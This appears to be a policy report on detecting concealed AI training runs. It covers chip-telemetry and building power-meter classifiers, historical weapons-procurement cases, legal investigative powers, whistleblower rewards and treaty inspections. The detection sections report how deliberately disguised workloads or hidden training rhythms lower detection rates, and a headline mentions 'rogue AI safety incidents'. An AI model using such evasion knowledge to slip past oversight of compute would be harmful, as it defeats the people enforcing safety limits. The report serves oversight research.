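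Nvidia's chips already report basic measurements of their own operation. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine of these once a second, including power draw, temperature, memory use and the rate at which data moved in and out. They carried out 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, from a laptop processor to the B200 that data centres use. Some runs trained AI models of different kinds, others ran finished models, and the rest did unrelated work such as rendering video, simulating physics or mining cryptocurrency. They then used labelled runs to train a random forest, a program in which several hundred simple decision trees each vote on the answer, to classify new runs.

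The classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It identified 98.9% of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 32. Accuracy was almost the same with 5 seconds of readings as with 30. The method works partly because training includes a step that running a finished model does not. After the model produces an output in training, the chips calculate how to adjust each weight, which takes about twice as many operations as producing the output.

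Accuracy falls against an informed adversary, to between 43% and 87% on the most difficult disguised workloads.

The false-alarm rate matters even when the operator is honest. If the institute ran an existing chatbot on all 4,000 chips, the classifier would flag about 120 of them as training at any moment, compared with more than 3,900 if the institute were training a model on all of them. An enforcer could easily tell these cases apart if errors on different chips were independent, but chips running the same program would probably produce the same error. One unusual but lawful program could therefore make a whole hall look like a training run, so the enforcer should ask what the program is before drawing a conclusion.

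The results also depend on the hardware. A classifier trained on data from one type of data-centre chip was more than 90% accurate on another type, but one trained only on data from consumer chips was often wrong more than half the time on data-centre chips. An enforcer would need to collect new examples for each generation of hardware, preferably before companies install it in large numbers.

A more basic problem is that the developer controls the equipment that produces the readings. Rahman and Tajdari state that their results hold only if the operator can't turn off, alter or fake the readings. Software alone can't guarantee this when the operator owns the machine, so the chips would need built-in protection. A cloud company can check a customer more reliably, because the customer normally doesn't control the hardware or the systems that collect the readings. An enforcer might still have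 to trust the cloud company.

### A meter on the building's power supply

An enforcer could avoid relying on the developer's equipment by fitting its own sealed meter to the cable that feeds the building. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) develops a method for this and tests it on simulated data.

The method is meant to identify training from regular swings in power demand. In a typical large run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time, pause to exchange results, then calculate again. Power demand rises during each calculation and falls during each exchange, about once a second in the simulations. A system answering users' requests has no such steady rhythm, because requests arrive at irregular times and the mix of requests keeps changing.

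The rhythm in real training also drifts, for example when a chip overheats and the others have to wait for it. A detector that looks for one fixed frequency soon loses the signal. Kimpson and colleagues instead used a method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves, which follows a signal as its frequency moves. It cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping slices of 16 seconds. In each slice, it measures how far the power at each frequency stands above the typical level. It then looks for the path through the slices with the highest score:

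score = (total signal strength along the path − penalty for changes in frequency) ÷ number of slices

The penalty is needed because random noise also has a strongest frequency in every slice, but that frequency jumps around. The penalty for following those jumps outweighs the gain in score, whereas a training signal keeps a high score because its frequency changes slowly. In one example without training, the best path scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91 for reporting a training run.

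Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of recordings without a main training run would cause a false alarm. Their method then detected every training run when the rhythm drifted moderately and 96% when it drifted severely. A standard test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with no drift but only 23% with moderate drift. Their method came within four percentage points of the best result any detector could achieve on the same data.

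The meter has to take at least two readings a second, and each reading should average over no more than half a second. Ordinary commercial meters measure power much more often than that internally but usually store only 15-minute totals. The enforcer would need to install a suitable meter or change how an existing one records its data.

If an enforcer tests each five-minute period separately with a 1% false-alarm rate, an honest data centre would cause about three false alarms a day, because a day contains 288 such periods. Combining the whole day's readings into one decision works better. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% for each full day, an enforcer watching 1,000 honest data centres would investigate about one false alarm a day.

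An operator who deliberately hides training can escape many of the five-minute checks, but the method still caught at least 87% of such runs over a day. In small-scale training tests, the strongest form of hiding also required 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result. If that held for a large run, the institute's 4,000 chips would take about 19 to 35 months instead of almost 10. The longer run would give inspectors more time to find it, though nobody has confirmed that hiding a run of that size would require the same proportion of extra compute.

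The table compares the two kinds of sensor when the operator isn't trying to hide anything.

| | Chip readings (Rahman and Tajdari) | Building's power meter (Kimpson and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Test data | Runs on real chips | Simulated data centres |
| Training detected | 98.9% | At least 96% |
| False alarms | 3.1% | 1% |
| Time needed for one check | 5 to 30 seconds | 5 minutes |
| What must be secure | The readings from the developer's chips | The enforcer's own meter |

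The power meter's figures are the less certain of the two because they come from a mathematical model, not a working data centre. The model assumes that power use during training cycles 0.5 to 1.5 times a second. Parshall's recordings of three real jobs on 8 or 16 H100s showed a much slower cycle, one every 10 to 16 seconds. Larger jobs may well cycle faster, but an enforcer would be wise to search a wider range, which Kimpson and colleagues say is possible if each slice of the recording is longer. The method also detects any regular cycle in power use, so machinery or a chip's own power controls could cause false alarms. Comparing measurements at several real data centres with the operators' records would show how often that happens.

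### What a confirmed training run leaves open

Both sensors are most useful when a developer has declared that it is not training anything. If the institute said its chips only ran an existing chatbot, several days of readings that indicated training would contradict that claim. But the institute says it wants the chips for scientific research. If it had declared that it was training protein models, the same readings would be consistent with its account. Neither study tested whether a sensor could tell a protein model from a language model.

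The sensors could still help the enforcer check the size of a run. At the speed in the earlier worked example, 4,000 H100s take about a month to reach 10^25 FLOP. If the institute had declared a run a tenth of that size, the run should have finished in about three days, so readings that indicated a month of continuous training would need an explanation. The explanation might be innocent, such as a series of separate experiments or a program that used the chips inefficiently, and the enforcer would have to ask for the training logs to find out.

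## What past secret weapons programmes show

Weapons inspectors and intelligence agencies had to judge suspicious purchases without seeing inside the projects they suspected. Official inquiries and historians later established what some of the buyers were doing. Their findings make it possible to compare what a purchase seemed to indicate with what it was actually for, which the chip-smuggling prosecutions don't yet allow.

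### Iraq's aluminium tubes

In 2000 Iraq's military procurement agency secretly began trying to buy 60,000 high-strength aluminium tubes, 81 millimetres wide and 900 millimetres long, for about $15 each. *Iraq's Aluminum Tubes* (Albright, 2003) traces the order through traders in Baghdad and Jordan to an Australian supplier and a Chinese factory. The factory shipped about 2,000 tubes in May 2001, and Jordan seized them in a US-led operation.

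CIA analysts concluded that the tubes were probably rotors for gas centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the form of uranium used in bombs. Specialists at the US Department of Energy thought they were more likely to be casings for artillery rockets. The American agencies disagreed even though they had samples of the tubes to examine.

The table lists the main arguments as the WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq (2005) reconstructs them. The president had asked the commission to find out why the intelligence on Iraq was so wrong.

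| Feature of the tubes | Why some analysts suspected centrifuges | Evidence against that reading |
|---|---|---|
| Alloy | It seemed stronger than a rocket would need | Russia, Switzerland and 12 other countries made rockets from it |
| Dimensions | Army analysts thought the walls too thick for a rocket | They exactly matched a rocket that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996 |
| Precision | The permitted variation in size seemed too small for a rocket | Iraq's earlier centrifuges had needed even greater precision |
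| Price | Up to $17.50 a tube suggested a high priority | An American manufacturer quoted $19.27 for a less precise tube |

Tests at a national laboratory showed that the tubes Iraq had ordered could enrich uranium, though a centrifuge it had built before the 1991 Gulf War was four to five times as productive. All the agencies therefore agreed that the tubes could work in centrifuges, and many analysts treated this agreement as evidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. But Iraq's rocket makers would have wanted the tubes whether or not such a programme existed. As evidence of a nuclear programme, the order had a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it should hardly have changed anyone's estimate.

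The buyers' dishonesty was also a poor guide to the tubes' purpose. The Jordanian trader falsely told the supplier that they were for car parts. However, United Nations sanctions barred Iraq from importing such tubes on its own for any purpose, so it had as much reason to lie about a rocket programme as about a nuclear one. Similarly, chip buyers who evade export controls have to mislead the seller even if they only want to run a chatbot.

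After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country for weapons, found no link between the tubes and centrifuges. It traced the demand for precision to a committee that had tried in 2000 to make the rockets more accurate. The committee cut the permitted variation in a tube's mass from 150 grams to 30. Iraq later accepted less precise, domestically made tubes for the same rockets, which didn't fit this account. The investigators attributed the inconsistency mainly to bureaucratic inefficiency and engineers' fear of their superiors. They relied heavily on Iraqi officials who sometimes contradicted one another, but they found no sign that anyone had tried to design a centrifuge around the tubes.

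### How one order came to carry the argument

American agencies had missed a real Iraqi nuclear programme a decade earlier. In November 1990 they judged that Iraq probably wouldn't have a weapon until the late 1990s, because they had detected no coordinated effort to build one. After the Gulf War they discovered a programme far larger than any intelligence service had suspected. The WMD Commission found that this experience made analysts determined not to be fooled again.

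After UN inspectors left Iraq in 1998, little new information came out, but analysts had physical evidence in the aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy. In October 2002 a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment by the American intelligence agencies, reported that most of them considered Iraq's pursuit of the tubes "compelling evidence" of a revived nuclear programme. The supporting evidence was weak. Iraq had tried to buy magnets and balancing machines, which also have non-nuclear uses, and had brought some of its former nuclear scientists back together. Reports that it had arranged to buy uranium from Niger came from forged documents, one of which gave the wrong day of the week for a meeting.

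Analysts could also have learned from what Iraq did not buy. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Evidence on Iraq's Aluminum Tubes Misrepresented*, Energy Department experts pointed out that a centrifuge plant on this scale would have needed hundreds of thousands of other specific components, and they saw no attempt by Iraq to buy those. The same check works for a chip order, since a large training run needs much more than chips.

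When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, CIA analysts called this a cover story. Denials and contrary evidence then counted in favour of the theory, which became almost impossible to disprove. In September 2002 the CIA rejected an officer's suggestion to obtain the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. An enforcer could avoid this by writing down, before an investigation, which findings would clear the buyer, and then looking for them.

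How the agencies settled the question made matters worse. Albright reports that roughly ten agencies each had one vote on the estimate, although few of them knew anything about centrifuges. The Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the tubes. A month earlier, the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, had told CNN that the tubes were "really only suited" for nuclear weapons programmes. The Arms Control Association's *IRAQ INTELLIGENCE FAILURES* says that administration officials played down the dissent when making the case for war.

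Albright suspects that some agencies voted with the administration. The WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed any assessment. But the Energy Department judged that Iraq was rebuilding its programme even without the tubes, and one of its analysts admitted to the commission that the department hadn't wanted to say otherwise just before a war.

### Centrifuge parts on a ship to Libya

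In the autumn of 2003 the cargo ship BBC China was heading for Libya with five containers listed as "used machine parts". It docked at Taranto in Italy on 3 October, with German and Italian consent, and officials found thousands of centrifuge parts in the containers. Tobey (2017), in *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case*, reconstructs the operation from interviews with former officials. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Libya calls the cargo "definitive proof" of a secret programme to enrich uranium.

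The ship's papers would have given an inspector little reason to open those containers. American and British agencies knew which ship to stop because they had first investigated the seller, A. Q. Khan, a leading figure in Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme, and penetrated his network. By 2000 they had learned that the network was sending centrifuge technology to Libya. Their spies later identified Khan's front companies, finances and factories on three continents.

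If the agencies acted on the first clue, Khan would learn that they were watching him and the rest of the network might survive, but while they waited, a customer might get closer to a bomb. Tobey explains that the CIA tried to reduce this danger by watching Khan very closely. Even so, another shipment of centrifuge parts escaped notice and reached Libya in March 2004, according to a Reuters article in Business Recorder about an International Atomic Energy Agency report. Libya itself, which had by then promised to disarm, disclosed the shipment.

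The seizure was useful even though Libya was already negotiating. Libya had approached Britain in March 2003 about giving up its weapons programmes, but the talks had stalled over inspections. Four days after the ship docked, a British officer confronted the Libyans with the evidence. They agreed to a visit by technical experts that month, and on 19 December Libya publicly renounced its nuclear and chemical weapons. *AQ Khan Redux*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that the seizure let Britain and the United States show how much they knew without exposing some of their sources. It is hard to say how much the seizure contributed to Libya's decision, because Libya also wanted foreign investment and its bomb programme had made little progress.

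American analysts had judged that Libya could produce enough uranium for a warhead by 2007, which inspections later showed to be unrealistic. The WMD Commission blamed a habit of assuming that a country that bought parts could assemble them. That assumption would probably mislead analysts less with AI chips, which arrive in working order, but a buyer still needs engineers who can keep thousands of them running together.

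### Weapons laboratories inside civilian biology

The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention banning biological weapons while greatly expanding its own programme, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012). Part of the new work took place in Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian biotechnology organisation. Western governments did not learn how large the programme was until staff began to defect.

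Vladimir Pasechnik, a Soviet scientist, received an unlimited budget in 1974 to set up a laboratory and recruit 400 of the best researchers. Officially, the laboratory worked on vaccines and crop protection. According to his obituary in the Guardian (2001), he realised he had joined a weapons programme only after the laboratory was running. If even a director could be mistaken, an enforcer can't rely on sincere answers from staff. The biologists at the institute with 4,000 chips might truthfully describe their protein research without knowing that their managers used most of the chips for something else.

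Pasechnik became the programme's first major defector in October 1989, according to a presentation by CISSM (2013), a security research centre at the University of Maryland. Soviet leaders had approved the expansion about 17 years earlier. Pasechnik revealed an effort ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated, according to another FAS page. A second senior scientist, Ken Alibek, left in 1992 after 17 years in Biopreparat. In his memoir, *Biohazard*, he writes that he gave American officials their first comprehensive picture of its work.

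Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had violated the convention, so the evidence does not come only from defectors, who may exaggerate their own importance. Later Russian officials have denied the violation. Zilinskas (2016) explains in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know about decisions at the top, and that the official documents are still classified. In an earlier article, Zilinskas says that defectors and former staff described only the ostensibly civilian part of the programme. The Ministry of Defence ran the larger part in strict secrecy.

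Other kinds of evidence are weak for biological weapons because a weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine laboratory and use much of the same equipment. The WMD Commission notes in its study of Libya that few features distinguish a biological weapons site in satellite images. American analysts had also seen Libya buy equipment that could serve a biological weapons programme, but inspectors who visited the suspected sites found that all of them had legitimate civilian uses. The commission still couldn't determine whether Libya had ever revived such a programme.

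Insiders can also mislead. Most of the American evidence that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories came from an Iraqi engineer codenamed Curveball, who had invented his story. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 reports of what he said, although the foreign intelligence service that handled him gave the Americans no direct access to him. The reports could not corroborate each other because they all came from him, but their number made his story look confirmed.

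### The Manhattan Project's leaks

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, leaked often. FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* describes the project's own history, which records that security officers handled more than 1,500 cases in which secret information reached unauthorised people and about 100 suspected cases of espionage. Most of the leaks seem to have been accidental. Yet the public did not learn of the bomb until the United States used it in August 1945.

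One reason is that a fragment of a secret means little to someone who doesn't know what it belongs to. In 1943 several Protestant ministers in the American South preached about the devastating energy in tiny quantities of uranium-235, which the Manhattan Project was working to produce. Investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. The congregations had heard about the physics behind the bomb, but they could not have learned from the sermons that their government was building one.

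Security officers also traced leaks to their sources and usually reprimanded and warned any project employee responsible, which helped keep the fragments from spreading. The total of 1,500 therefore partly reflects how hard they looked, and a less vigilant project might have leaked more but recorded fewer cases.

The Manhattan Project's security officers missed the leaks that mattered most. Aftergood (2014) points out in *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* that Soviet agents had penetrated the project, although its internal history, written in 1944, maintained that prompt action had stopped any substantial amount of information from reaching foreign spies. The Soviet government learned of the bomb because it had people inside the project and knew what to ask them. Similarly, an AI enforcer might hear many stray remarks about a secret training run and not recognise their significance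 unless it had specialists who could connect them with chip orders and building sites.

### How the known cases were chosen

Like the smuggling prosecutions, these cases can't show how often purchases expose concealment, because they leave out every programme that stayed hidden. Several official inquiries examined the aluminium tubes because a war followed, but an agency that mistook an innocent order for a weapons purchase and then dropped the matter would probably never publish its mistake.

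Successes are also hard to study because governments protect the sources behind them. Much of the intelligence on Libya is still classified. RUSI reports that no interdiction as significant as that of the BBC China has occurred in the two decades since. Smuggling networks may have become smaller, or governments may have become worse at finding them, and a count of seizures can't show which.

### How AI chips compare with nuclear and biological goods

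AI chips share some features with both kinds of goods. The table compares them on the points that most affect what an enforcer can infer from a purchase.

| | Centrifuge parts | Biotechnology equipment | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| How specialised | Few uses besides enriching uranium | Many civilian uses | Made for AI, but not for any particular kind |
| Lawful market | Small | Large | Very large |
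| Physical traces of the work | Emissions and large plants | Few | Heat and electricity use |
| Time to a dangerous result | Years | Years | Days to months once the chips are running |

A shipload of centrifuge parts is strong evidence of a secret weapons programme because few buyers have an innocent use for them. AI chips are just as sophisticated, but most work done with them is lawful. The institute's order is therefore more like the aluminium tubes, which suited both the purpose analysts feared and the one Iraq declared. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for chip imports far above the known needs of a region's declared facilities. A similar comparison in 2001 would have pointed to Iraq's rocket programme, since it used exactly those tubes.

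A seller's records are more useful to an enforcer when the seller has few lawful customers. Khan's network was implicated in efforts to sell to Iran, North Korea, Libya and perhaps a few others, so anyone who penetrated it could treat every customer as a suspect. Nvidia's complete sales records would contain mostly lawful buyers, so any one order would be weak evidence of a violation. However, counting a buyer's chips does put a ceiling on how much computing the buyer can do, whereas no count of biological equipment would have shown Western governments how much weapons work Biopreparat could carry out.

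Nuclear inspectors can also look for physical traces. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, explain that uranium enrichment and plutonium production give off detectable emissions or need large, visible plants. Final assembly of a weapon can happen in a small laboratory, so inspectors concentrate on the nuclear material. Proposals to track AI chips follow a similar logic, because research on algorithms is even harder to see than weapon assembly. But a chip used to train a prohibited model carries no residue that an inspector could swab. The finished model can also be copied with almost no effort, so seizing the hardware afterwards would not remove the danger as seizing enriched uranium would.

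Speed is probably the greatest difference between those weapons programmes and a hidden AI project. American agencies estimated in the 1990s that Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough material for a bomb. They could follow Khan's shipments to Libya for about three years before intervening, because Libya was still far from a weapon. The institute could finish a training run at California's threshold in less than 10 months, and a hidden cluster of a million H100-equivalents could do it in little more than a day. An enforcer would have almost no time to investigate a cluster that large after training began, so it would need to notice the purchases or the construction beforehand.

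Allison and Herzog observe that detection methods have tended to improve in bursts after a crisis, while commercial technology keeps advancing between crises. Nuclear inspectors, for example, gained broader powers in consenting countries only after the discovery of Iraq's hidden programme in 1991. An AI enforcer that waited for a similar shock before registering chips would have to trace all the hardware sold in the meantime.

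## Insiders, inspections and the legal power to follow up a suspicion

An enforcer that notices a suspicious purchase in time still has to find out what the buyer is doing, and the buyer holds most of the hard evidence. Enforcers usually get it in steps, each more intrusive than the last. The table shows what American law requires at each step.

| Step | Grounds needed | Who may act | What it can produce |
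|---|---|---|---|
| Question to the developer | None | Anyone, but the developer can decline to answer | An explanation to check |
| Demand for records | A lawful investigation to which the records are relevant | An agency with jurisdiction | Logs, invoices, messages |
| Interview | None if voluntary, otherwise the same as for records | An agency with jurisdiction | The project's purpose, and where to look next |
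| Visit | Consent, a licence condition, a neutral inspection plan or a warrant | A regulator or export-control agency | A count of the chips and a look at what they are running |
| Search and seizure | Probable cause to expect evidence of a crime | Police or federal agents with a judge's warrant | Hardware, weights and files |

Agencies need little evidence to demand records. In a 1950 case about the Morton Salt Company, the US Supreme Court held that an agency may investigate on suspicion alone, or to assure itself that nobody is breaking the law. In the earlier example of 10,000 buyers, those flagged by one screen had a 2.2% chance of being guilty, which would be enough for a records demand but surely not for a search warrant. Judges don't put a number on probable cause, the standard for a warrant, but the 50% chance for buyers flagged by two independent signals would come much closer to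 meeting it.

Each step can provide grounds for the next. Suppose the institute says all 4,000 of its chips are in one hall, but the electricity bills it hands over show the hall drawing 1 megawatt when the chips would need about 6. That contradiction would justify a visit. Knowingly lying to a federal agency is also a crime in the United States, so a false answer may support a warrant when the chip order alone could not.

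The last step, a criminal search, is not available under every law. Wilfully breaking export controls is a crime, but SB 53 provides only for civil penalties, so a breach of it would not by itself justify such a search. Questioning a developer also warns it that it is under suspicion, so an enforcer that fears losing evidence could begin by ordering the developer to preserve its logs. This would be a small burden for an honest developer.

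Searches are worthwhile because, as Scher points out, researchers benefit from recording their ideas and experiments, which often leaves a paper trail. For a treaty, he suggests search warrants approved by an international judge whom the host country has accepted. A purely national system might be too lenient with its own developers, and foreign officials acting alone might overreach.

### Why insiders can reveal a purpose

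Chip sensors can show that a training run is under way, but not why. Someone who worked on the run may know what the managers wanted the model to do, why they chose the data and whether they discussed the legal threshold. That knowledge matters most when a law depends on what someone intended or knew. An engineer who attended the institute's planning meetings could testify that the institute "intends to use" more than 10^26 operations, which would bring it under SB 53 before it had used that many.

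Proving what a company knew is also a common difficulty in export cases. Lawfare, a legal-affairs publication, reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security is reluctant to impose even civil fines without evidence that a company knew of the violation. A shipping record can show that chips reached China, but proving that the seller expected them to go there usually requires a message or a witness.

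An insider can also tell the enforcer which log or folder to ask for. That may be more useful than the insider's testimony, because once investigators have the document, a court can rely less on the insider's honesty.

### Paying for information

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, runs the reward programme that AI researchers most often propose as a model. People who volunteer original information that leads to sanctions of more than $1 million receive between 10% and 30% of the money collected. From 2011 to the end of its 2024 fiscal year, the SEC awarded over $2.2 billion to 444 people, according to the National Law Review. *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) reports that awards fell to about $60 million in 2025, then rose to more than $158 million in 2026. The total is now about $2.4 billion.

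Rewards also attract many useless reports. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) records about 27,000 tips, of which two people sent roughly 12,000. The SEC granted awards in 31 enforcement actions that year. Even excluding those two people's tips, it received almost 500 tips for every rewarded case. This ratio is only a rough guide to quality, since awards are often for tips from earlier years and a good tip earns nothing if the sanctions are too small.

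The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would create a similar programme for export violations, run by the Bureau of Industry and Security. Informants would receive 10% to 30% of the fines collected, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). The Bureau would have to run a secure reporting platform, keep informants' identities confidential and send them updates every 30 days. The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May 2026, but it is not yet law on the latest record available. The House version left committee in April 2026, and the House had not voted on it by June, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025).

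The rewards could be large. The Bureau can fine a violator up to twice the value of a transaction, according to *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, a brief supporting the bill from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. If someone diverted the institute's $125 million order, the maximum fine would be $250 million and the informant's share would be $25 million to $75 million. Foreigners could also claim rewards, which matters because most export violations happen abroad. Insiders have come forward without such a reward. In March 2025, Singapore arrested three people after an anonymous tip in a case involving $390 million of AI servers.

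Informants can be rewarded only if a fine is collected. In 2025 the SEC recognised one informant who had saved its staff significant time, but paid nothing because it had collected nothing. IAPS concedes that this could be a common problem with chips, since small resellers in Singapore or Malaysia may have no American assets and too little money to pay. But it says that the large server makers and distributors, where violations may also occur, have a presence in the United States.

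The bill gives the Bureau 60 days to decide whether a report is credible and, if so, open an investigation. That would be quick for a smuggling case, but in 60 days the institute's 4,000 chips could complete two training runs at the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

### What protects AI staff who speak up

AI employees may have more to lose than most informants. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million of vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). California's SB 53 offers no reward to informants. The law caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so even a reward of 30% of the maximum penalty would be $300,000, far less than Kokotajlo stood to lose.

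SB 53 protects employees from retaliation if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to a manager who can investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the developer's response.

Sayidali and colleagues object that SB 53 protects warnings about danger only when the danger is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. This is a serious gap for safety warnings but matters less for a concealed training run, because SB 53 separately protects covered employees who report a breach of the law itself, whether or not they predict a disaster. SB 53's protections would not cover an electrician or data engineer at the institute, though California's general whistleblower law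 protects employees who report suspected illegality.

Kwon and Casper point out that New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections of its own. The state's general whistleblower law is broader than most because it protects more than reports of illegal conduct. No federal whistleblower law specifically covers AI staff. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one has broken a law. Senators have offered almost the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, extending it to contractors, who build and maintain much of the hardware.

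In the European Union, the general Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, but it doesn't offer rewards. The AI Office has an online channel for anonymous reports.

Even with good laws, employees have trouble proving why they lost a job. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and Sayidali and colleagues argue that this uncertainty is enough to discourage others from objecting.

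### Why a secret can last

The chance that a project leaks depends on how many people understand it and how loyal they are. Suppose n people know, and each has the same independent chance q of reporting it. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If each person independently has a 1% chance of reporting the project, a team of 10 has about a 10% chance of producing a report, a team of 100 has a 63% chance, and a team of 300 has a 95% chance. If the managers choose people who are ten times less likely to talk, the chance for a team of 100 falls to about 10%. Colleagues also influence one another, so one arrest might silence a whole team. Biopreparat went about 17 years without a major defector, even though it recruited 400 researchers for one laboratory.

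The number of people who need to know about a concealed project may shrink. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any treaty takes effect. He also guesses that making frontier research illegal would cut the total effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. The people who carried on despite a ban would probably be more committed than those who stopped, and so less likely to report each other.

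A foreign government may dismiss an informant, threaten the person's family or block contact with outsiders. Scher suggests asylum guarantees that cover relatives, and Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews so that staff don't have to find a way to reach an inspector. Regular interviews also protect informants by making it normal to talk to inspectors. A government could show good faith by ordering its staff to report violations, as CIA director James Schlesinger did in 1973 when he told all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter.

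Inspectors can interview several people separately about when a run started, which data it used and who approved it, and compare their answers with the logs. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its inspectors the right to interview staff at a site. Interviews need little preparation, but Baker and colleagues consider their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how well accomplices can lie. Polygraphs would not solve this, since scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening. Honest witnesses can also misremember dates or not know the real purpose of the work. Scher adds that the researcher's own country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, but an official in the room could also frighten the witness.

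He also proposes that high-risk organisations periodically submit a statement, signed by five or more employees from different divisions, that no prohibited research is active or planned. This would require more of staff who would prefer to stay silent. To hide a project, an organisation would need signatories who were either willing to lie or unaware of it.

Some reports will be false. A company may want to tie up a competitor, or a dismissed employee may want revenge. The SEC requires informants to swear that their information is true, and in 2025 it barred five people over frivolous claims for awards. An AI enforcer should also ask for a detail that it can check without the informant, such as the name of a computing job or the serial number of a server. Until it has checked such a detail, it should count reports that trace back to the same person as a single report, as the Curveball case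 showed.

### A right to inspect that nobody has used

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member state demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which may not refuse. No member has ever demanded one. New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, relied on inspections that required no accusation.

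| | Challenge inspection (chemical weapons) | Inspection under New START |
|---|---|---|
| What starts it | A member state's suspicion of a violation | Either country's choice |
| Where inspectors can go | Any site in a member state | Bases and other sites covered by the treaty |
| Number allowed | No fixed limit | 18 a year for each country |
| What can stop it | A three-quarters vote of the convention's Executive Council within 12 hours | The host country withdrawing its cooperation |
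| Use | None | More than 300, until March 2020 |

The right to request a challenge inspection may go unused because the threat of inspection at any time deters governments from cheating, which leaves no reason to send inspectors. But deterrence can't be the full explanation, because Western governments openly accused Syria of keeping chemical weapons after it joined the convention in 2013, and none of them requested a challenge inspection. They supported other kinds of investigation instead.

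Requesting a challenge inspection has several drawbacks. The accuser may have to reveal how it learned about the site. If the accused country moves the evidence before inspectors arrive, the inspection may appear to clear it. The accused country may also demand an inspection in return, and an ally may object to the quarrel. The first request also looks more hostile with every year that passes without one.

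New START avoided much of this because inspections were routine. A country could use one of its 18 visits to inspect a base it suspected without revealing its suspicion. An AI treaty could set a similar quota for declared data centres. If a country declared 100 sites and inspectors chose 18 at random each year, each site would have an 18% chance of a visit that year. Routine inspections would not cover undeclared sites, so a treaty would still need challenge inspections for those. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues includes challenge inspections among its methods for locating chips.

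Routine inspections can also stop. The United States and Russia stopped New START visits in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia later refused to resume them and suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

The timetable for chemical weapons inspections would be slow for AI. Inspectors give at least 12 hours' notice before arriving in the country, and the host then has up to 108 hours to let them into the site, so access can take five days. A hidden cluster of a million H100-equivalents could finish a training run at California's threshold in 28 hours. Inspectors who arrived afterwards might still find the chips and logs, but they could not be sure of recovering every copy of the model.

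### Powers over AI companies today

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is already using compulsory powers on leading developers. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported the agency's demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 15 October. The FTC is looking into possible breaches of consumer-protection law, according to *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News). OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). People at other AI companies have received similar demands.

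The FTC largely avoids the circular jurisdiction problem. It has authority over these companies because they do business with the public, so it doesn't have to know how much compute they used before it can ask for information. It is one of the few bodies that could demand a company's training logs now, provided the logs were relevant to a suspected deception or unfair practice. But training a large model in secret is not in itself unfair or deceptive. The FTC also has little authority over genuine non-profit organisations, so it might have no power over the institute.

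The SAFE AI Act, a federal discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). It would also let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and the draft has not become law.

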